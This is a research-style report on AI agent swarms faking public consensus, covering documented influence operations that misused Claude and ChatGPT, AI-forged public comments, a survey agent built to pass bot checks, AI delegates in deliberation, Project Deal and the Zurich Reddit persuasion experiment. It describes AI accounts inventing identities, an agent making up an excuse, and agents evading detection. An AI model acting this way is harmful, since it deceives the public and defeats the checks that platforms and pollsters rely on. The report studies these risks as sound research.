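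Older research on people suggests that this effect levels off quickly. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after a group of actors had given the wrong answer. A single actor had almost no influence. Three led people to give the wrong answer about a third of the time, and larger groups added little. One ally who answered correctly removed most of the effect. If personas work the same way, a few in a discussion may be nearly as effective as a hundred, and a large swarm would gain mainly by appearing in many discussions at once.

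### Simulated campaigns

Agents can coordinate a campaign without being told how, at least in simulation. AI CERTs describes a University of Southern California experiment in which agents were told only to support a candidate and worked out a joint strategy. In the research paper, Orlando and colleagues report that telling agents which others shared their goal was almost as effective as letting them deliberate and vote on a plan. Similarly, Mediratta and colleagues' coding agents mainly needed to know each other's instructions.

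As the simulated agents coordinated more closely, their messages also became more alike and they promoted one another's posts at more similar times, both of which are signs that platforms look for. To be as elusive as the one Schroeder and colleagues imagine, an attacker's swarm would have to coordinate closely while keeping its personas different. This is difficult because agents based on the same model tend to write alike even without being told to.

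The simulated public also consisted of language-model agents, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond. Committed minorities can overturn conventions among agents, but people can check what a persona tells them against their own memories, their friends and newspapers.

Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to faking public agreement. Olejnik and colleagues, cited in the October 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues, found that small open-weight models on ordinary hardware can write short political messages in the voice of a persona. A complete campaign would cost more, because an operator also needs accounts that platforms don't remove.

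### What real operations have done

The same October paper finds "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. This carries particular weight because its lead author, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, also led the *Science* article that warned of them. Schroeder and colleagues divide AI-supported campaigns into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
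2. People direct a set of personas with different identities.
3. Agents adapt their messages and targets, and coordinate across accounts, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work.

Nearly all the documented cases belong to the first two levels, but one from 2025 came closer to the third. According to a statement by Anthropic quoted by CISO2CISO, an operator used the Claude model to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their posts and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator was aiming for long-term contact and moderate political messages, an approach consistent with the theory of swarms.

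In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In the first, Russian operators ran a supposed research center on relations between India and Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and sometimes to forge leaked documents.

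Their most successful trick needed very little text. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that would feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and the story reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. In other cases, the operators took credit for successes they had not caused, so their reports are unreliable evidence of their influence.

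In the second campaign, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed.

Investigators rate the spread of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity on a single platform that doesn't spread, to 6. OpenAI's ratings for the two campaigns come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table adds another OpenAI case and three from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

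| Operation | Main use of AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian research center | Internal reports, some forgeries | 5 |
| Iranian journalists: articles | Polishing articles and pitches | 4 |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans and content in several languages | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines and invented stories | 3 |
| Malaysian election platform | Building and running about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
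| Iranian journalists: comments | Comments on social media | 2 |
| China-origin comment network | Comments on several platforms | 2 |

The campaigns that relied on fake accounts spread least. In the China-origin network, OpenAI found that often the only replies came from the operators' other accounts. OpenAI also found that, across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, stories placed in real media generally spread further than posts from fake accounts. The scale measures how far material spreads, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

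Parts of the swarm strategy have appeared in practice. Anthropic traced about 70 news sites to a single operator, who used Claude to rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the rewritten stories. The sites were clumsily coordinated, with several publishing nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. In another operation, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", people studied Facebook's recommendation system and planned repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. They were attempting the kind of adaptation that Schroeder and colleagues expect from agents.

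These cases give an incomplete picture because AI companies mainly see misuse of their own models. An operator can avoid these companies by using an open-weight model, and a swarm that worked as intended would look like ordinary members of the public. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. None of the operations that Anthropic describes used its strongest models. The lack of evidence for autonomous swarms is therefore a good reason to doubt that they are common, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could build one.

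### Is attention the real limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. People already have access to far more false content than they will ever read, so producing more of it does little to get propagandists the attention they lack.

Two Six Technologies studied Russian and Chinese fake accounts over three years and found that the typical one received a single like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI has increased the speed and scale of production. But faster production is of little use to an account that nobody reads. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity of propaganda and improve its quality, but considers its effect on public opinion an open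 question.

A swarm can fake attention as well as content. Platforms show people what others seem to like, so artificial likes and views could win a post real readers. The Malaysian platform was built on this idea. Its dashboard let customers choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. But Anthropic found no sign that the operation had spread into real communities.

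A swarm could also reach people by joining their existing conversations, as the 100 personas from 2025 did, without having to attract an audience first. In a neighborhood group with 20 active members, people read nearly everything, and five added personas would make up a fifth of the active accounts. Simon, Altay and Mercier's objection is much weaker for groups this small than for national debates. Outside investigators are also less likely to examine such groups.

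A few fake accounts do become popular. Each year, Two Six found about 15 pro-Russia accounts with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post. These accounts posted much of the original material that the other fake accounts repeated, and many of the reactions came from real people. Accounts like these could act as X and Y in the earlier example. The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026 instead used the existing audiences of real news outlets. In both cases, operators still had to win people's attention, and AI made only part of that work easier.

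### Mali and Ethiopia

The effect of a swarm would also depend on the country it targeted. Schroeder and colleagues examine this in two African countries with recent armed conflicts, but don't report a swarm in either. In the region as a whole, 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. Radio is still the most widely used news source in 38 countries surveyed.

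Where few people use the internet, a swarm could reach fewer people directly. But those who are online include many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders, who pass on what they read through radio programs and conversations. Their listeners can't see which account made a claim, and a correction posted online may never reach them. Journalists and election monitors who use social media to gauge public opinion could also mistake a fabricated consensus among the minority who are online for the view of the whole country.

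In Mali, the risk comes from the disorder of public information. The army, separatists, jihadists and foreign governments all promote their own versions of the conflict, and citizens report on it faster than anyone can check. In one survey, about 68 percent of journalists and other media workers said they worried about censorship or censored themselves. It is already difficult to tell a grassroots campaign from an organized one, so a swarm's personas would be hard to detect.

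Ethiopia's government has assembled a "media army", pays activists and influencers, and mobilizes supporters abroad. These people already divide up tasks, aim messages at different audiences and respond to events, much as a swarm would. AI-generated videos and music supporting Ethiopia's claim to a Red Sea port have circulated on X and TikTok, with help from former officials. Agents could speed up this work without replacing the people who do it.

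Campaigns in many African languages are more likely to combine people and agents than to rely on a fully autonomous swarm, because models perform worse in these languages than in English. A persona may make mistakes that a native speaker notices at once. Human operators can correct these mistakes and add their own credibility to the message. The software that platforms use to find coordinated accounts and hate speech also works less well in these languages, so it may miss a campaign in Amharic or Bambara that it would have caught in English.

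## What agents change in consultations, deliberation and voting

While a fabricated consensus on social media affects decisions only indirectly, by changing what officials and voters believe about public opinion, consultations, surveys and votes bring people's views into a decision directly. Agents can enter these procedures as false participants, as helpers that organize the discussion, or as delegates that negotiate, deliberate or vote on a person's behalf.

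### Four standards

In the early 2000s, concern grew in the United States that the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair, for instance to older patients. Over 20 years and many rounds of consultation, patients, experts and advocates worked out a new ten-variable formula, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to show what public deliberation can achieve and how slow it is.

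Democratic deliberation has four aims. Each person should have an equal voice, so nobody gains extra weight through money or spare time. People should exercise independent judgment instead of repeating a common source. Participants should give reasons and get answers to them. Finally, people should be able to contest the decision, so they need to know how it was made and who can change it.

These standards are hard to meet for a large population. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, wide participation and thoughtful discussion. A national vote gives millions of people an equal say but doesn't require them to discuss the question, while a citizens' assembly discusses it thoroughly but has room for few people. Agents could reduce the time deliberation takes, but they also make participation easy to fake.

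### Comments from people who never wrote them

In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution in much of Southern California voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reprinted from the Los Angeles Times, reports that the board's proposals usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigns. The agency asked a small sample of the senders to confirm their messages. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five.

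Five replies are too few to show how many messages were false. Even if they came from a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages. People inside the agency thought the messages almost certainly influenced the board, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

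Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites newspaper reporting on a similar case in the San Francisco area, where a campaign used another platform, Speak4, to send at least ten emails in people's names without their consent. Sierra Club is a party to the dispute, as it supported the Southern California fees.

How much harm false comments do depends on whether decision makers count them. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law requires federal agencies to address the arguments in comments, but not to consider how many they receive. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules and found that agencies use them. Of the comments they matched to a newly added provision, 26 percent had wording that the agency took directly into the rule. A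 single good argument may therefore achieve more at a federal agency than 20,000 copies of a bad one, while an elected board may well react to the number of comments.

False names can do harm even where only arguments count, because some comments offer personal experience as evidence. For example, the value of a comment about a child's asthma attacks near a refinery depends on whether the child exists.

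A petition depends on its number of supporters. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that AI could make citizen-initiated referendums much cheaper by drafting the law, finding likely signers and tailoring the arguments to each of them. In his imagined example, set in 2029, a proposal for mass deportation reaches the ballot within days and wins 58 percent of the vote. Checking signatures would not have prevented this, because the signers and voters are real people who were persuaded by fake personas.

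### Survey answers written by AI

Opinion surveys depend on equal voice and independent judgment, so each answer must come from a different person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent to answer surveys while posing as different people. It received an age, income, education and other traits that matched census figures, and it remembered its earlier answers. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

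The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. It refused 97.7 percent of tasks that would have revealed superhuman ability, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. Adding one sentence that told it to favor Republicans raised support for the party's 2028 presidential candidate from 38 to 97 percent. The agent still reported its original party affiliation, so checking the balance of parties in the sample would not have detected the change.

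A small number of such answers can change the result of a close poll. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 false answers for the other candidate reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US election. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per answer. However, the attacker would also need accounts with a polling company, and the company would have to select them for the poll. Polls that contact people at random by telephone or address are probably immune.

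These experiments show that agents can pass as respondents, but not how often they do. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that these people rarely failed and agents often failed. One checks for unnaturally fast or even typing, and others hide an instruction in transparent text that only software reads. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

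| Source of the answers | Failed a test |
|---|---|
| People observed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed may be people who looked up an answer or pasted text. A study funded by Prolific, a survey company, found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies, but 16 percent of 400 answers from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise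 it. Still, both studies found by far the highest share of suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk.

An agent can avoid detection if its designer knows the tests. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew the whole survey build an agent to take it, and the agent passed every test it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so anyone using it to collect the fee would lose money. But someone who wanted to change a poll's result would not need to make a profit, and 52 answers at that price would cost only $324.

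Real people can also undermine a survey by letting AI answer for them. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Each person still counts once, but if many of them paste answers from the same model, those answers are not independent.

### A mediator that writes the common position

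AI can also help real participants reach agreement. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
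3. A second model predicts how each member would rank these statements.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading statements.
5. Members rank those statements themselves and criticize the winner. The system then writes revised versions for a final vote.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. The original study had 5,734 participants, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine's speed may matter more than this modest advantage, since it writes a statement in seconds while a human mediator needs several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the procedure than before it.

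The Habermas Machine does well on equal voice because it gives each member's predicted ranking the same weight in the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues report that its first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more than proportional weight. Members also write their own opinions before seeing anyone else's, which protects independent judgment.

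The machine does less well at getting members to give reasons and answer each other's. Members write only to the machine, never to one another, so an objection can change the statement without anyone replying to the person who made it. The critic Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation. A statement can win broad support by leaving out the point that divides the group. Members can criticize the result, but they cannot easily see why the second model predicted that they would like it.

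The machine is also a central mediator that reads every opinion and writes every statement, so any bias it has affects all the groups that use it. In Pol.is, an older tool, participants vote on each other's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. It maps where they agree and disagree without writing a common position, but nobody has to explain a vote.

### Carrying points between small groups

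Louis Rosenberg's conversational swarm intelligence divides the mediator's job among many agents. The software splits a large group into rooms of about five people, small enough for everyone to speak. An agent in each room listens for important points and passes them to an agent in another room, which raises them there. A good argument can reach the whole group, although nobody reads the entire discussion.

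In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues gave groups of about 35 people an intelligence test of visual puzzles. The groups answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. Any way of pooling 35 answers, including a simple vote, would produce some of that gain. In an earlier pilot study, people in smaller chat rooms contributed 30 percent more, and more evenly, than people in one large chat room. Rosenberg heads the company that sells the software. Results on puzzles with correct answers are also weak evidence of how the method would work when participants' interests conflict.

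People in these rooms can answer one another directly, which the Habermas Machine does not allow. But when an agent brings in a point from elsewhere, the participants cannot question the person who made it or check whether the agent has changed its meaning. Although the method has no central mediator, agents that all use the same model may distort arguments in the same way.

### Summarizing mass input

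Some public consultations receive more text than officials can read. In 2017, one proposal on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments. At least seven US federal agencies now report using AI to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Their own research software groups nearly identical comments, extracts the claims from one comment in each group, and matches those claims to parts of the proposed rule and to the agency's replies. For the 2017 proposal, it found 88 percent of the matches that an earlier researcher had identified from the agency's citations.

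Grouping similar comments keeps a form letter with 20,000 signatures from burying the other comments. Grouping works less well if AI words each letter differently, as CiviClick's custom letter tools are meant to do. A tool that summarizes comments is also a central mediator, and if it misses a commenter's point, that person may never find out.

Citizens can also use AI to write their comments, but the comments may then reflect the model's leanings instead of their own views. Spangher and colleagues had five models comment on 558 federal proposals and compared the results with people's comments. Only 5 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims, and fewer than 1 percent drew on experience, compared with 6 percent of people's. When GPT-4o mini and a commenter addressed the same point, the model's comments agreed with 68 percent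 of claims from government bodies but only 38 percent of those from labor unions. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, whose comments agreed with 68 percent of claims from industry and 61 percent of those from unions. Telling models to write as a particular kind of commenter did not remove the bias.

The table compares the four kinds of helper.

| Helper | What people contribute | Central mediator |
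|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, rankings and critiques | Yes, it writes the statements |
| Pol.is | Short statements and votes | Partly, one program draws the map but writes nothing |
| Conversational swarm | Discussion in small rooms | No, agents pass points from room to room |
| Comment analysis | Written comments | Yes, it decides what officials see first |

### How closely delegates match people

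All these helpers need people to take part, but a delegate can act when its user is absent. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an agent that votes as the person would from a "trustee", which votes in the person's best interests, even against their wishes. Researchers can test the first kind by comparing its answers with the person's own. They have no similar test for trustees, because people disagree about what their interests are.

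Delegates can match people's views fairly well when built from detailed information about them. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents matched the participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own when asked again two weeks later. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) notes that without such personal detail, some models predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities. Delegates built only from someone's age, sex and income could therefore represent minorities less accurately.

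Artificial survey respondents are less accurate on new questions. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested them for the survey company Verasight, which has an interest in showing that human respondents are still necessary. One system came within about two percentage points of real polls on approval of President Trump and voting for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Public deliberation is often about such questions, on which AI systems have few earlier polls to learn from.

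### Delegates that deliberate

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that uses delegates, with 159 agents and 140 deliberations. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion from these notes, propose a common statement and rank other agents' proposals. The website combines the rankings to choose a winner, using the same kind of election as the Habermas Machine. The agents write the statements themselves, without a central mediator, but a single platform counts the rankings.

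Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those written after an interview about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, even though nearly all the agents had substantial notes about different people. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike. The comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, but it suggests that a delegate without information about a person's views on the topic produces its model's default opinion.

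Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their opinions, or may never have checked them. Correcting an agent changes only what it writes in future, so the user has to find and fix each earlier opinion by hand.

Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations. The site's method produced the most representative statements, but they were vague, scoring about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. AI judges gave these scores, so the test does not show whether the users would have accepted the statements. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) points out a more basic problem. Agreement among agents after a debate can be evidence that they are right when the question has a known answer,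 but political questions have no such answer.

### Project Deal

AI agents that bargain for people can be unequal in ways those people don't see. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

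Anthropic also ran three other versions without telling participants how the versions differed. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. Across all four, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so users could not make up for a weaker model that way.

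People with the weaker agent did not notice. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Baronchelli explains that they could not see the deal they might have had. The survey did show them their results from all four versions, but these were difficult to compare because each version contained different purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

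This was a small test in a friendly market, among volunteers at the company that makes both models. The gap could be larger in a more competitive market. The agents also said things their users had not told them. One agent, while arranging an afternoon with a colleague's dog, apologized for a late reply and blamed a house move it had made up. That was harmless, but an agent representing someone in a public consultation could also invent an experience, and officials might treat it as evidence.

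### Wider participation or borrowed opinions?

The strongest case for AI delegates is that they could represent people who would otherwise have no say. Someone with two jobs may not have time to attend a citizens' assembly or read a 300-page proposal, which benefits well-organized groups. A delegate could read the proposal, find the part that affects its user and submit an objection. Even an imperfect delegate might make participation more equal.

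But a delegate that mostly expresses its model's views also affects everyone else. If 36 of 54 opinions come largely from the same source, that source has far more influence than any one participant, and people who wrote their own opinions count for less. The result looks like broad participation, so it may be harder to question than a low turnout. Personal interviews on each topic reduce this problem, but they use some of the time delegates are supposed to save.

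Delegates may also keep people from learning through deliberation. A person who hears a good objection may change their mind, or at least understand why others disagree, but when only the agents deliberate, the user may learn nothing. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their platform cannot detect whether a user who later changes a view has learned something from the deliberation. A delegate also depends on its user's existing views, and the user may not have any yet on a new question.

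Inequality between delegates could become a political problem as well as a commercial one. If stronger models have the same advantage in arguing as in bargaining, people who can pay for them would gain influence even though every delegate has one vote. People without an agent may do even worse. Baronchelli cites experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants, choosing between similar products or papers, favored those with AI-written descriptions. If agencies use such assistants to sort comments, letters that citizens write themselves could be at a disadvantage.

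The result is also harder to contest. Baronchelli notes that users authorize each deal their agents make, but nobody authorizes the standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. Similarly, thousands of delegates could together reach a position that nobody authorized. A citizen can correct their own delegate, but that may not change the outcome, and there may be no official who chose the outcome and could reverse it. This problem is smaller when delegates only advise, because a person or an elected body still makes the decision and has to defend it.

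## What happens to trust when people cannot tell who is real

Swarms can damage public debate without posting anything, because people who know that swarms are possible may stop believing real speakers. They may lose trust in what other people say online, in counts of opinion such as polls, likes and comments, and in the institutions that rely on those counts. If a patient complains online about a local hospital, for example, readers may dismiss the complaint as a bot's work. A hundred such complaints may seem no more convincing than one, and a health authority that acts on them may look gullible.

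### How well people recognize agents

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, participants chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without that persona, they chose it 36 percent of the time. Most participants made small talk. Saying something strange or telling the other side to ignore its instructions worked better, but few participants tried either. Neither age nor knowledge of language models consistently helped participants identify the person.

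Someone reading an existing discussion can't question the participants. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people a real Reddit thread beside one that a model had written on the same topic. These readers mistook the artificial thread for the real one 39 percent of the time, while random guessing would have produced an error rate of 50 percent. Longer threads were not significantly easier to judge.

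People did better in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where they told agents from humans with 72 percent accuracy. However, the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, a clue that an operator could remove. The models tested by Jones and Bergen, and by Bouleimen and colleagues, are much less capable than those of late 2026, which are probably harder to recognize.

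Even 72 percent accuracy would produce many false accusations. A reader who correctly recognized 72 percent of the agents and 72 percent of the people, and called every account that seemed artificial a bot, would falsely accuse 28 percent of the people.

| Agents among the 1,000 | Agents accused | People accused | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 280 | 100% |
| 50 | 36 | 266 | 88% |
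| 200 | 144 | 224 | 61% |
| 500 | 360 | 140 | 28% |

The fewer agents there are, the more likely an accusation is to be false. A reader could spare most real people by accusing only the accounts that look most like agents, but would then miss more agents.

### Real people accused of being bots

WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who wrote a comment to help someone and got a reply claiming that AI had written it. Over five months, she defended herself against about a dozen such accusations.

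People who accuse others of posting AI-generated comments often seem to have little evidence. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026), an analysis of 25 million comments on Reddit and Hacker News, compared human-written comments that drew accusations with similar ones that did not. The features that statistically distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which comments drew accusations. The researchers conclude that calling a comment "AI slop" has become a way to decide who belongs in a discussion.

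Suspicion was better founded in an earlier period. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied more than a million checks that people ran between 2020 and 2023 on Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. Accounts that many people checked had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended later. The suspensions are more independent evidence, because the scores came from Botometer itself. These users judged whole accounts, often with years of posts, whereas someone who calls a comment "slop" may have read only a paragraph. Most of the checks also predate the wide use of language models.

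An account's behavior can be misleading too, since people also post repetitively by hand. Graham and Carlon (2026) make this point in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, their study of the mass posting of a mushroom emoji on Reddit. Some people who accuse others of being bots may not care whether they are right. In *You Are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner studied these accusations on Twitter. According to Elmas's summary, they found that people increasingly used the accusations to discredit opponents in political discussions.

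People can earn less in bargaining when others take them for AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can agree on a split without the third. Every player was human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI. In groups with both labels, the players presented as AI earned about 18 percent less. Other players left them out of agreements somewhat more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so people who have an AI bargain for them might also earn less.

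Labels made little difference in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), where people contributed to a shared fund. Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and differed by only a few tokens between groups labeled human and groups labeled AI. Players saw only combined results, so they could not single anyone out as they could in the bargaining game.

Participants in both experiments were told who was AI, while an accusation only raises doubt, but doubt alone can lower trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which suspicion of AI authorship lowered trust in personal profiles even though people had written all of them. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), this penalty appears when readers believe that only some of the texts in front of them come from AI, which is now the normal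 situation online. People do not always act on their doubts, though. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), participants suspected that one member's posts came from AI but still tolerated them for several rounds.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts, according to their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

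The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three methods. Generic replies used only the post. For personalized replies, a second model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third method used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

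| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

The researchers concluded that language models can be far more persuasive than people in a real setting, but their figures are weaker evidence than they look. They cover only 478 posts, because the team left out posts that were later deleted. The baseline includes careless replies as well as good ones, and the human replies were not randomly assigned. Still, the personalized replies also did better than 98 percent of the forum's most experienced and successful members. Personalization itself added almost nothing, much as Hackenburg and colleagues found.

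The accounts also lied about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. In 43 percent, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. Users may therefore have awarded deltas for invented testimony rather than better arguments.

According to the draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. But Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of a 404 Media report. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved, which readers of a single comment cannot see.

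The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Their announcement, included in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the team had switched to personalized arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

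The ethics commission had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Once the case became public, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

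Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. One reader of the article wrote that they would stop letting anyone online change their mind if such bot accounts became common. These reactions show anger and worry, but they do not show whether members participated less afterwards.

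### Doubt about counts, evidence and institutions

Counts of opinion are especially easy to doubt because readers cannot check each person behind a total. Suppose 60 of 100 comments support a plan and 40 oppose it. If a reader thinks one operator could have written 30 of them, then as far as the reader knows, the real commenters might favor the plan by 60 to 10 or oppose it by 40 to 30. The reader can no longer tell which side has the majority, even if all 100 comments are genuine. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so the site's own counts had included fake members. It is therefore well established that agents can distort these counts, as they can online surveys, but how far people have stopped believing honest counts as a result is mostly inferred.

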